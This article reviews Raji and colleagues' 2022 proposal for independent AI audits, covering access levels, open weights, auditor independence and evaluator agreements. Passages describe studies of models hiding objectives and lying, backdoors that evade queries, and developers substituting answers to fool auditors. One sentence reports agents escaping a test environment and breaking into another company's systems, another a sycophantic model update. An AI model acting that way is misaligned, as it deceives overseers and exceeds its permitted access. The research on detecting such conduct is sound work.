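# Raji and colleagues on third-party audits of AI: access, independence and legal protection

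## The 2022 proposal for outside audits of AI

An audit of an AI system evaluates the system against stated expectations to help hold someone accountable for it. The expectations may come from a law, a technical standard or the developer's own claims, and the evaluation may be a statistical test or a close reading of documents. New York City passed a rule in 2021 requiring audits of automated hiring tools, and around the same time bills in the US Congress and the European Union proposed audits or impact assessments for a much wider range of systems. Under most of these schemes, the company under scrutiny would carry out the audit itself or hire someone to do it.

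*Outsider Oversight* (2022) was written by Inioluwa Deborah Raji, who studies algorithmic accountability at Berkeley, and Peggy Xu, Colleen Honigsberg and Daniel Ho, who were at Stanford. They objected that lawmakers were ignoring long experience with audits in other fields. Using social science research on how accountants, factory monitors and food inspectors behave under different rules, they worked out what outside auditors of AI would need. They concluded that requiring more audits will do little by itself, because what an audit achieves depends on who picks the auditor, what the auditor can see and what happens to the findings.

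### Who counts as an outsider

The auditee is the company or public body whose system is being examined. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own products. In a second-party audit, a contractual partner of the auditee, or someone that partner hires, examines the system, as when a city checks facial recognition software it is buying. A third-party audit is done by an "ostensibly independent" party engaged for the purpose, usually applying standards fixed in advance. Raji and colleagues give two quite different examples. In one, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examines a medical AI tool before it goes on sale. In the other, Facebook itself engaged Business for Social Responsibility, a non-profit, to assess the human rights impact of Facebook's entry into Myanmar.

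Raji and colleagues therefore add the idea of external oversight, which is scrutiny by people who neither work for the auditee nor have a contract with it. This includes journalists, academics and campaign groups, although few people would normally call their work an audit.

Other papers define second and third parties differently. *Who Audits the Auditors?*, a 2022 survey of the field by Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, counts every contractor of the auditee as a second party and reserves "third party" for people who have no contract with the auditee. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a proposal for a European audit system, likewise puts the big accountancy firms in the second-party class. A consultancy's report on its own client can therefore be a second-party or third-party audit depending on the definition, so readers can infer little about independence from the label alone.

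### What outsiders found

The best-known case for external oversight is a test of commercial software that guesses whether a photographed face is male or female. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) examined two existing sets of test photographs and found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of the other. They then built their own set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on a six-point scale. The researchers ran three companies' products on the portraits and scored them separately for darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

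In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) found that the firms named in the first audit had since reduced their overall error on the same portraits by between 5.72% and 8.3%. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, still misclassified 31.37% and 22.50% of darker-skinned women, respectively. The comparison fits well with the explanation that public naming caused the improvement, but it cannot prove this because the firms were not assigned to the two groups at random.

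Raji and colleagues contrast this with the record of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that regularly tests face recognition products. Before Gender Shades, they write, NIST had failed to measure demographic differences in that test, and so overlooked for years that the systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. This claim is somewhat too broad, because Buolamwini and Gebru themselves report that a 2015 NIST study of gender classification had compared women's faces with men's and used country of origin as a stand-in for ethnicity. But none of the study's ten locations was in Africa or the Caribbean, so its sample could hardly show this gap. That arguably helps Raji and colleagues' case, since it suggests that a competent public body, even with vendors cooperating, can miss a harm because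 of how it frames the question.

### Why company audits fall short

The investor Kai-Fu Lee had suggested that audits might work better than regulation, and pointed to ESG, the reporting of companies' environmental, social and governance performance. Raji and colleagues see ESG as a warning because its categories are so broad that a certificate can mean almost anything, companies often choose and pay their own certifiers, and nondisclosure agreements can keep unwelcome findings secret.

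Raji and colleagues argue against relying on internal audits, first because these address the concerns of a company's customers, who may not be the people at risk. A firm that sells policing software looks after its customers, the police, but the residents whose safety is at stake never use the product. Internal auditors also tend to focus on what they can measure. Critics faulted Twitter, Facebook and HireVue, a seller of automated job interviews, for concentrating on fairness while neglecting privacy, misinformation or whether the product worked.

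Companies also have a conflict of interest when they audit their own AI. Google dismissed researchers on its AI team and blocked critiques of large language models, which later became central to its product plans. Facebook reportedly suppressed its researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation. Some companies would rather not know about harm at all. Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that lawyers would not allow internal audits, because limiting liability meant keeping "plausible deniability around harm".

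Raji and colleagues would keep internal audits but say nobody should rely on them alone. They also complain that the laws that give outsiders access give it to very few. The draft EU Digital Services Act gave access to academic researchers, and the American bills relied on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which was so short of capacity that one bill proposed 75 new posts for it.

### Five design features and thirteen schemes

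To compare audit systems across industries, the authors break each one down into five features:

- target and scope: how a company comes up for audit, and against what criteria
- independence: who selects and pays the auditor, and whether auditors must rotate
- privileges: access to confidential material, and protection against retaliation
- professional standards: training, accreditation and rules of method
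- post-audit action: recommendations, disclosure and other consequences

Raji and colleagues apply the list to 13 existing schemes, ranging from organic food labels to clinical trials. Two are first-party, one is second-party and ten are third-party. Two of the third-party schemes show how much audits with the same name can differ.

| | Company financial statements | Nursing homes |
|---|---|---|
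| Who faces an audit | Every company covered, repeatedly | Every home covered, repeatedly |
| Who selects and pays the auditor | The company | The regulator |
| Auditor | Private firm | Public inspectors |
| Accreditation required | Yes | No |
| Rotation required | Yes | No |
| Access | Site visits, financial statements, governance frameworks | Site visits, clinical records, surveys, interviews |
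| Afterwards | Recommendations | Recommendations and public disclosure |

In the financial scheme, the company pays the auditor, and most of the other rules exist to offset the influence this gives it. All six third-party schemes in which the auditee chooses and pays the auditor require accreditation, while the four that use public inspectors do not. Public inspection is limited by staffing, however. Only the nursing home scheme covers everybody, and the other three wait for a complaint or a sign of risk. The disclosure row overstates the difference somewhat, since anyone can read the audit reports of listed American companies in a government database, as Raji and colleagues mention elsewhere.

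All 13 schemes give the auditor some way into otherwise confidential information. Outside auditors of AI, by contrast, mostly have to manage without.

Drawing on their survey, Raji and colleagues warn that a third-party audit may be "functionally indistinguishable" from a first-party one if the company hires the auditor, decides what the auditor may examine and see, and has no duty to publish the result or act on it. The company then has as much control over who does the audit, what they examine and who learns the result as it would if its own staff did the work.

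### The recommendations and the evidence behind them

Raji and colleagues would start with a national incident reporting system where people can file complaints about algorithms. Regulators would look for products that draw repeated complaints and use contracts or bounties to direct auditors to them. The proposal also calls for public disclosure of which algorithms are in use, because a person who is refused a flat may never learn that an algorithm made the decision. Auditors should then address a question specific enough to answer, such as whether an advertising platform breaks a particular provision of the Fair Housing Act, because "Is there bias?" is too vague.

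Complaints can help predict problems, but they can also underrepresent some groups. Complaints about nursing homes predicted how the homes did at later inspections, and one study found that reports to the US database of vaccine side effects predicted true safety problems. But residents of low-income and minority neighborhoods complain less to city hotlines about street conditions. One study of complaints to the US consumer finance regulator found a similar skew, while another found, if anything, more complaints from minority neighborhoods. A system that simply counted complaints could therefore send auditors to the wrong places, so Raji and colleagues ask designers to correct for differences in who reports.

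Raji and colleagues propose an AI audit oversight board modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the collapse of Enron, an energy company whose auditor had approved its books. The AI board could sit inside a public agency or be separate from government. It would vet auditors, set the scope and standards of their work and discipline misconduct. It could also require companies to rotate auditors and stop auditors from selling other services to the companies they examine. Raji and colleagues would prefer that a regulator choose the auditor or that a central fund pay for the audit. They cite a randomized trial in which environmental auditors reported more accurately once the audited firms no longer paid them.

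**Mediated access.** Raji and colleagues consider lack of access the most serious weakness in AI auditing. They reject trade secrecy as an excuse, because every other scheme they studied gets around it. Under mediated access, vetted auditors work through an intermediary or a controlled interface, and the company never hands over its system. NIST already does this for face recognition, where companies run their models through an interface the agency specifies. Mediated access differs from structured access, in which the developer sets the permissions and limits, and from open weights, in which a model's learned parameters are released for anyone to download and run. Raji and colleagues say that access should match the scope of the audit, but do not specify how far into a model's internals that access should extend.

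**Accreditation in preference to licensing.** The value of training is fairly well established. In a study by Ho, food inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60 percent of the time about how to apply the health code, and a randomized trial found that training and peer review made inspections more accurate and consistent. Better-trained teams of factory monitors found significantly more violations. Clear rules also help, up to a point. Belgian financial auditors made fewer errors after standards became more rule-based, but other research found that very detailed standards encourage box-ticking.

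Government licensing has a weaker record. Several studies found that changing the licensing requirements for accountants had no meaningful effect on quality, stricter rules for dentists did not improve patients' results, and the findings on teachers conflict. Licensing also reduces the number of practitioners, which is a serious drawback in a field with few auditors. Raji and colleagues therefore prefer accreditation through a professional body, open to journalists, law firms and public interest groups as well as academics. An auditor who sold an auditee's information to a competitor, or handled its data carelessly, could lose the credential. The evidence for accreditation itself is thin, because the studies cited measure training, rule-writing and licensing, and the paper supports accreditation mostly by pointing to existing schemes that use it.

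Raji and colleagues propose a registry of audit results. Every audit would end in a report, and the registry would make summaries available to the public or to people who pass a vetting process. Companies could no longer hide bad results, regulators would learn of problems directly, and standard-setters could use the findings. Raji and colleagues also want audits to be repeated, because recurring audits found that Facebook was still discriminating in job and housing advertisements after it had said it would stop.

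Evidence that disclosure improves behavior is mixed. A study in Berlin found that food businesses complied better with safety rules when inspectors' results became public, while research elsewhere found similar schemes ineffective. Ho studied restaurant grading in ten jurisdictions and found inflated and inconsistent grades. One scheme drew inspectors away from more serious hazards. Disclosure is also expensive, and listed companies spent an average of $2.2 million complying with the financial reporting rules of the 2002 law. Raji and colleagues therefore settle for summaries. They point out that the accounting board does not publish the defects it finds at an audit firm if the firm repairs them within 12 months, and that the FDA removes confidential material before it releases its summary of a medical device.

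### The 2021 version, and what the authors left open

Raji had presented a more compact plan the year before. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) describes its three parts: a national incident reporting system, an independent board to certify auditors and set standards, and access to data, which companies would have to grant and a regulator would arrange. The plan named the FTC as the regulator. The FTC already had legal powers to obtain information from companies, which it could share with qualified auditors, and it had an incident database, a vetting process and the means to enforce the law. Raji thought the agency could act within "the next couple of years".

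The 2022 proposal has more parts than the earlier one and, unlike it, doesn't specify how to bring the reforms about. Raji and colleagues deliberately leave open whether to use legislation, regulation, enforcement or self-regulation. This makes their proposal harder to dismiss on the ground that one agency lacks the staff or the will, but also harder to carry out.

They also acknowledge that their evidence is selective, though drawn from many fields, that they group research on government inspections with research on private audits, and that their analysis is mainly American. Another limit they admit is that they review each design feature separately, although the features probably depend on one another. For example, they suggest that access may be of little use if the auditor is not independent. This limit is the most serious because their central claim is that an audit system works or fails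 as a whole, but the studies supporting it mostly vary one rule at a time.

### Do audits lead to accountability?

Diakopoulos (2026) stresses in *Auditing AI Behavior* that an audit produces information and somebody else has to act on it. Raji's related work suggests that this often does not happen.

*Who Audits the Auditors?* surveyed 152 people in and around the field, 56 of whom had worked on an audit. Among the auditors, 80% had recommended changes that the auditee never made. Of the 43 who answered a question about unmet needs, 28 could not get the auditee to commit to fixing problems by a set date, and 23 had no power to require changes before a system went into use. Only four of the 43 auditors asked for documentation supplied a link to any results. Lack of access ranked lower among the unmet needs than the 2022 paper's emphasis on it would suggest, but that ranking combines all kinds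 of auditor. No first-party auditor reported lacking the necessary access to data or technical details, whereas 58% of second-party and 50% of third-party auditors did. These percentages are rough because the groups are very small (the survey reached only 11 third-party auditors).

Survey respondents placed two of the 2022 recommendations, a central body to oversee AI systems and formal accreditation of auditors, among the bottom three of 13 possible interventions. Nearly three-quarters wanted regulation spread across agencies that know their own industries. Respondents ranked mandatory audits first, notice to people subject to automated decisions second and incident reporting third.

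In *AI auditing*, a paper that Raji co-wrote, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) compared 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 with the work of journalists, civil society, governments, law firms and consultancies. Only some of the audits led to consequences. Among academic studies of particular products and models, 32.5% of abstracts mentioned some form of "bias" and 14% mentioned "accountability". Journalists had the most visible effect, and campaigners also won concrete results: the American Civil Liberties Union obtained an injunction in Idaho against welfare cuts that an algorithm had determined. The comparison slightly favors the non-academics, because the researchers collected academic papers systematically but picked prominent organizations from the other fields. The researchers also found that the type of auditor mattered less than whether the audit named a specific target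 and made specific demands.

The tools available to auditors show a similar imbalance. For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, including Raji, catalogued 390 tools and interviewed 35 practitioners. They counted 184 tools for setting and managing standards and 116 for measuring performance, compared with 43 for discovering harms, 13 for advocacy and two for communicating results. They found no registry of audit reports. Some interviewees also distrusted access controlled by a company, which could withhold what mattered or make auditors reveal in advance what they were looking for. One journalist said that "inside access can actually be a trap" and preferred to study a system's outputs from the outside.

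## How much access an audit needs, and whether open weights supply it

Raji and colleagues call lack of access "the most significant vulnerability" in AI auditing, and their examples suggest that even invited auditors may learn little. HireVue commissioned an audit that reviewed the documentation for just one of its job candidate assessments and did not independently test its data or models. Social scientists who worked directly with Facebook received incomplete data and no clear guide to what it contained. In other fields too, auditees can influence results by controlling what auditors see or by knowing when inspections take place. Audits by PricewaterhouseCoopers missed several major violations, partly because managers had screened information and interviews in advance, and patients found English hospitals cleaner during inspection periods.

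Raji and colleagues model their remedy on the interface in NIST's face recognition test. As they describe it, the interface gives NIST a model's results but not its internal workings. Even with this interface, NIST overlooked racial gaps for years, since auditors can only use an interface to find what they think to test for.

The main text of the 2022 paper does not discuss open weights, so its bearing on them has to be inferred. Raji and colleagues complain that companies set the terms of access and that the law admits too few kinds of auditor. Open weights solve both problems because anyone can download them. But the paper also calls for someone to vet auditors, perhaps the proposed oversight board, and for access to match the scope of the audit, and open weights meet neither condition.

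### What auditors can see at each level

A neural network processes an input through a series of layers, each of which does arithmetic and passes its results to the next. The weights are the numbers, learned in training, that the network uses in this arithmetic. The activations are the intermediate results for a particular input. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes five levels of access.

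| Level | What the auditor gets | What this makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for any input the auditor chooses | Test sets, manual attempts to provoke failures |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an output | Attacks that use those probabilities as a guide |
| De facto white-box | Freedom to run any process on the model, but not to copy its weights | Stronger automated attacks, study of internal mechanisms, further training |
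| White-box | The full model, including its weights | All of the above, plus copying |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, documentation, internal test results | Checks on data, methods and company decisions |

De facto white-box access matters most for the dispute over open weights because it lets auditors examine a model without possessing it. Mediated access can therefore go much deeper than NIST's interface. Casper and colleagues suggest providing de facto white-box access through special software interfaces, secure research rooms and legal agreements.

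How much access an audit needs is disputed. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) liken an audit with black-box access to crash-testing a car, and an audit with access to the weights to crash-testing the car and inspecting every component. They consider black-box access the minimum. Training data or a description of the architecture cannot replace it, because developers can produce very different models from the same data or design. Queries test the actual model, work on any architecture and expose fewer trade secrets.

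Earlier the same year, Casper and colleagues argued that nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so queries easily miss rare failures and backdoors, hidden behaviors that only a particular trigger sets off. Auditors also cannot tell whether a safe answer came from the model or from a filter around it. A developer who knows the test can change the model's answers to it without fixing the underlying flaw. This last point undercuts Cen and Alur's claim that black-box results are certain to match how a system behaves in practice. Their claim holds only if the company answers auditors with the same system, and in the same way, as it answers everyone else.

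### Trading access for data and computing power

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured what extra access is worth. Ho co-wrote the 2022 proposal and Cen co-wrote the case for black-box access as a minimum. For each audit task, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job, and varied three resources:

- access, from the model's final answer, through its raw scores or probabilities, to its hidden layers (those between input and output)
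- data, meaning the number of queries or transcripts
- compute, meaning the number of parameters in the probe

They ran every combination 64 times. If two combinations produce equally good audits, an auditor can make up for less of one resource with more of another.

The probe had to estimate a model's fairness gap, which is the difference between its average predictions for two groups. If a hiring model recommends 60% of men and 45% of women, the gap is 0.15. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with different gaps and gave the probe 4 to 100 queries. A larger probe reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe had at least about 10,000 parameters. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap can be calculated from the model's outputs alone.

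A dishonest developer can manipulate an audit by receiving one query but reporting the model's response to another. For example, an auditor might ask how a lending model treats a certain applicant, and the company might send back the result for a similar applicant who received the opposite decision. Goyal and colleagues simulated this with 1,500 small classifiers, choosing substitute queries that were as close as possible to the original and produced a similarly confident answer.

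They scored the probe by AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen manipulated answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.50 is chance. With only the model's final answers, the probe stayed at about 0.50 however much data or compute it had. The raw score added 0.08 on average, the hidden layer nearest the output 0.06 and the layer nearest the input another 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. The probe therefore needed more than the final answers to beat chance, but even with all of this access its average AUROC was only about 0.69. That average includes the smallest probes and datasets.

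**Lies by language models.** The third task used transcripts from four language models, each consisting of a question and the model's reply. In some cases, hidden instructions had told the model to deceive the user. A reply counted as a lie if the model had such instructions and gave a wrong answer to a question that it otherwise answered correctly. The probe received the question and reply but not the instructions. The average AUROC scores were:

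| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

An auditor with one hidden layer and 100 transcripts did slightly better than an auditor with thirty times as many transcripts and no access to the model's internals. Each further layer added 0.01 or less to the score. For this task, an interface that returned the activations of a single layer would have supplied nearly all the benefit of access to the internals. Full access added 0.21 to the score on Mistral's model but only 0.08 on Google's Gemma, whose lies were easier to spot from the text. On Mistral's model, extra transcripts could make up for the layers an auditor could not see.

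The probes did much worse on kinds of lies that were not in their training data, such as a model denying that it knew something when a user stated a harmful purpose. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When the probes used hidden layers, extra training data slightly lowered their scores on unfamiliar lies. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes had partly learned to recognize the instruction to lie. The drop in scores on unfamiliar lies is a serious problem for real audits, since auditors will rarely have labeled examples of the exact kind of deception they are looking for.

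The numbers are a rough guide at best, because the classifiers in two of the tasks had just five inputs each and the lie detection task used benchmark transcripts, not conversations with real users. The scores also cover only these probes, and a better method might do more with the same resources. The grid left out training data and the freedom to retrain the model. All four language models were open-weight, so the researchers could extract hidden layers without asking a company. The results suggest that partial access may be enough for some audits, but the study relied on full access to find this out.

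### The search for hidden objectives

The best-known evidence for deep access comes from a 2025 auditing game in which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a language model a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. According to Goyal and colleagues, auditors with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only send queries and receive replies through an API failed. Because the successful auditors had both the weights and the data, the comparison cannot show how much the weights contributed. The game did not test access to weights without training data, which is what companies that publish weights usually provide.

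In *AuditBench*, a larger test, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of an open-weight Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and taught all of them not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, with up to ten guesses each time. Using ordinary chat alone, it identified the behavior in 35.5% of runs. The best black-box tool, which had a second model write many varied passages for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. No white-box tool did as well, and one that pushed the model's activations toward honesty reduced success to 22.3%.

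A model's internals may still hold useful information. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent often neglected a tool or failed to turn the tool's evidence into a correct guess. White-box tools helped with some of the models that had learned their behavior from written descriptions. The best black-box tools also needed more than a chat window, because they had the target continue raw text or finish a reply that someone else had begun. A company could offer "black-box access" and still block these methods.

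Access to weights also made little difference in a test of medical models. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, planted one flaw in each of 24 models that predict how stroke patients will fare, and had GPT-6 Astra audit them through queries alone. It found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. Liu and Yang also supplied the weights of two unaltered neural networks, but this barely improved the auditor's description of how the networks behaved. The description accounted for 95.1% of the variation in their predictions with the weights, compared with 94.7% from queries. However, 60% of the 1,089 checkable problems that the auditor reported failed the planned check, so somebody has to verify such findings. Each model had only 25 inputs, so queries can cover it far more thoroughly than they can cover a language model.

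Researchers planted the faults in all these tests. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a study of methods for explaining language models, cautions that tools that find planted behaviors may not work as well on behaviors that arise naturally.

### The case for open weights

When auditors download an open-weight model and run it themselves, the company cannot refuse a test, learn what they are looking for, or replace an awkward answer with a better one. In Goyal and colleagues' second task, auditors who saw only final answers could not detect such a substitution.

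Publishing weights also brings in more evaluators. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue that it extends oversight to regulators, campaigners and researchers whom a company might never invite, and lets them attack a model with the same tools criminals would use. The framework comes from Concordia AI, an AI safety organization, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open models, which has an interest in the conclusion. But Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) similarly write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, that a wider pool of evaluators makes the discovery of flaws more likely, though not certain. The release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025, for example, allowed independent safety research on a system close to the frontier.

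A third advantage is replication. If a company changes or withdraws a hosted model, outsiders can no longer repeat earlier tests. Downloaded weights stay the same, so a skeptic can check an auditor's finding years later. Sheshadri and colleagues built their test from a published model, then released their altered versions for others to study.

These benefits apply only to models that companies choose to publish. Bengio and colleagues estimated at the start of 2026 that the best open models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. That is close enough for much safety research, but auditors cannot establish what a particular closed system does by testing an open model in its place.

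### The case for mediated access

Mediated access can reach systems that will never be public, including the strongest closed models, models still in development and the hiring or policing software that worried Raji and colleagues. It also lets developers correct mistakes after release. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, after outsiders found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, the company restored the previous version. It could not withdraw gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model, and this one has over three million downloads a month.

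People can also alter open models. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that a safety test of one version provides little information about modified copies. Researchers removed the safety training from one Llama model with less than $200 of computing. Toh and Jain would keep the weights of the most capable systems private but require structured access for auditors. Their argument is mainly about the danger of release, however, and an audit of the original weights remains valid for anyone who uses them unchanged.

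The main weakness of mediated access is that it usually depends on the company's consent. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report that outsiders still get access to leading systems only at the developers' discretion, and often only through an API. Sometimes they get even less. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, they could not query the main model involved, so they lacked even the minimum access that Cen and Alur consider necessary. NIST's test differs because a public agency designs the interface. Whoever controls the interface decides which questions auditors can ask, so mediated access through an independent body offers more than structured access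 through the developer, even at the same technical level.

A developer can also combine the two approaches. Bengio and colleagues note that companies can give auditors full access before publishing a model's weights, or release a model to progressively larger groups. If the audit comes before publication, a bad result can delay or stop the release rather than only serve as a warning.

### What the weights leave out

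An auditor might need more than a model's complete weights. Bengio and colleagues point out that most open-weight releases omit the training data and training code. Without these, auditors may find a bias but struggle to trace it to a source.

Weights also reveal little about what a company knew or intended, which often matters in law. Cen and Alur give the example of Facebook's news feed, where around 2017 one of the formulas used to train the ranking system counted an emoji reaction five times as much as a "like". The company's own data scientists found that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, but the public learned of this only in 2021, from a whistleblower. The ranking model's weights might have shown outsiders that it favored such posts, but they would have needed internal documents to learn who knew and when.

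A chatbot product combines a model with instructions from the company, filters, stores of documents and often tools that let it act on other systems. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a guide to investigating AI incidents, treats access to the records of these components as separate from access to the weights. An investigator may have either without the other. Logs are especially important after an accident, because they record what the system did and which tools it used. For a hosted model, the company usually holds these logs and could show them to an auditor. Publishing the weights makes a model easier to study, but when thousands of people run copies on their own machines, its use is harder to trace because no single party has the full record.

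Some developers disclose much more than weights. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) describe a language model of about 1.6 billion parameters from the company Gensyn. They released its entire pretraining dataset, the code, copies of the model saved every 100 training steps and a tool for repeating any step, so that outsiders could verify that the published data and method produced the published model. Outsiders cannot verify this from an ordinary open-source release, because computers round numbers as they add them, and different chips add them in different orders. Repeating the same training on different chips therefore produces slightly different weights, and a developer could blame rounding for a discrepancy that came from undisclosed data.

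Gensyn's software fixes the order of every calculation, so an ordinary computer can repeat one step and get exactly the same result as the original cluster of 48 processors. No single auditor could afford to repeat the whole run, but many auditors could each check a few steps. A complete check would expose a backdoor inserted with undisclosed data. It would not remove biases in the disclosed data, though auditors could look for their source.

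This precision made training about five times as expensive as with standard software. Partly for that reason, Donaghy and colleagues used roughly a tenth as much text as the developers of a comparable open model, and OPEN-1B scores lower than that model on benchmarks. Nobody has shown that the method is practical for a frontier model, and a frontier developer would also have to publish its training data.

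## Who chooses and pays the auditor, and who controls the report

An auditor with excellent access can still write a lenient report. Raji and colleagues argue that companies ideally should not choose their auditors or pay them directly, because auditors who want repeat business have a reason to please the client. For example, drivers tend to stop using emissions testing stations that fail their cars, which pushes stations to compete by being lenient. Raji and colleagues cite similar findings on credit rating agencies, supply chain audits and accountancy.

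Auditors who also sell a client other services have more to lose if they displease it. Arthur Andersen earned consulting fees as well as audit fees from Enron, and many observers think its fear of losing a lucrative client contributed to accounting that overstated Enron's profits by $1.5 billion. Later research mostly supports this concern. Financial auditors did poorer work for clients who seemed willing to buy other services from them in the future, although one study found no such effect on the expert reports that accounting firms write for takeover targets.

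Monitors were also more lenient with suppliers they had inspected before, according to an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits. The evidence that forcing auditors to rotate would help is mixed. One study of accounting firms found few benefits from changing the lead partner, though companies corrected more of their past accounts in the first two years after a change, perhaps because someone had taken a fresh look. Rotation also means losing the knowledge an auditor has built up. Raji and colleagues point out that an auditor might need a long time just to understand how a large platform stores its data on housing advertisements.

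### A randomized trial in Gujarat

The best evidence on independence comes from a two-year trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had been required to hire private auditors to measure their emissions three times a year. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports risked losing their certificates. Despite these rules, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements, because plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study.

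Duflo and colleagues took all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly assigned about half to a new system, which had four parts:

- the researchers chose each plant's auditor at random
- a central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, initially 45,000 rupees
- staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements, without warning
- in the second year, more accurate auditors earned more

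Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings fell just below it. The new system made such false reports 80% less likely. Auditors under the old system understated pollution by 0.30 standard deviations on average, and the new system closed between half and 70% of that gap. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the improvement held when the researchers compared each firm's audits under the two systems, so it did not come from using better auditors. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants.

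Raji and colleagues rely on this trial in their argument about payment, but Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together and could not separate the effect of who paid from the effects of random assignment, repeat measurements and higher fees. They expected the parts to depend on one another, since a plant could easily bribe an auditor whose work nobody checked. The fees came from the study's own funds, so the trial also doesn't show who would pay for such a system permanently.

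The Gujarat evidence does support the 2022 paper's broader claim that the parts of an audit system have to work together. Gujarat already had certification and a limit on how long an auditor could serve the same plant, but neither had kept auditors honest while plants chose and paid them. Copying the system for AI would be harder in one respect, because a second auditor would need the same access to the same version of the model as the first, while anyone with the right equipment can measure a chimney's emissions again.

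### Hiring software and New York's audit law

Companies can shape the audits they commission, as two sellers of hiring software did. Pymetrics helped frame the questions in what its auditors called a "cooperative audit". HireVue decided the scope of its audit by the consulting firm ORCAA, released the results through its own public relations channels and made people sign a nondisclosure agreement before they could read the report. Raji and colleagues found that lawmakers were doing little to prevent this. The European Commission's proposal for the Digital Services Act counted auditors as "independent" even though the company chose and paid them. New York City's proposal for hiring tools required an "independent auditor" but did not explain how to select or vet one.

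New York's proposal became Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023. Employers that use automated hiring tools must have them audited every year for race and gender bias and publish the results. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers and the required notices to job applicants from 13. The rest did not necessarily break the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether it covers their tools.

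Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, so a tool that selects 30% of women and 40% of men scores 0.75 for women. Lawyers often treat a score below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Wright and colleagues suggest that employers' discretion may explain the high scores. An employer with a bad result could decide that the law did not cover its tool and publish nothing.

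### The case for voluntary agreements

Raji and colleagues prefer a system that needs an outside body to run it, but a company can let auditors in without waiting for such a body. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the access included the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

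Access of this kind can reveal risks that tests of a finished product would miss. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that a model may do serious harm inside the company developing it long before release, and that much depends on how well the company monitors it. Apollo therefore favors embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company by agreement with it. Companies have good reasons not to publish everything these evaluators see. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some of the information could help malicious actors or reveal commercially sensitive details of training. Its solution is to show this material to evaluators, who publish their evidence and conclusions.

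Anthropic and OpenAI both promised embedded evaluators in September 2026. Within days, more than 100 researchers and heads of organizations had signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Daniel Ho, a co-author of the 2022 proposal, was among them, as was Joy Buolamwini. The signatories asked for:

- evaluators with full editorial control, no significant other business with the company and no payment that depends on their findings
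- several evaluation organizations at each company, free to disagree in public
- publication of findings and evidence, subject only to time-limited redactions that protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security
- protection against retaliation, including funding that survives an unflattering report
- access equal to that of the company's own highly privileged employees

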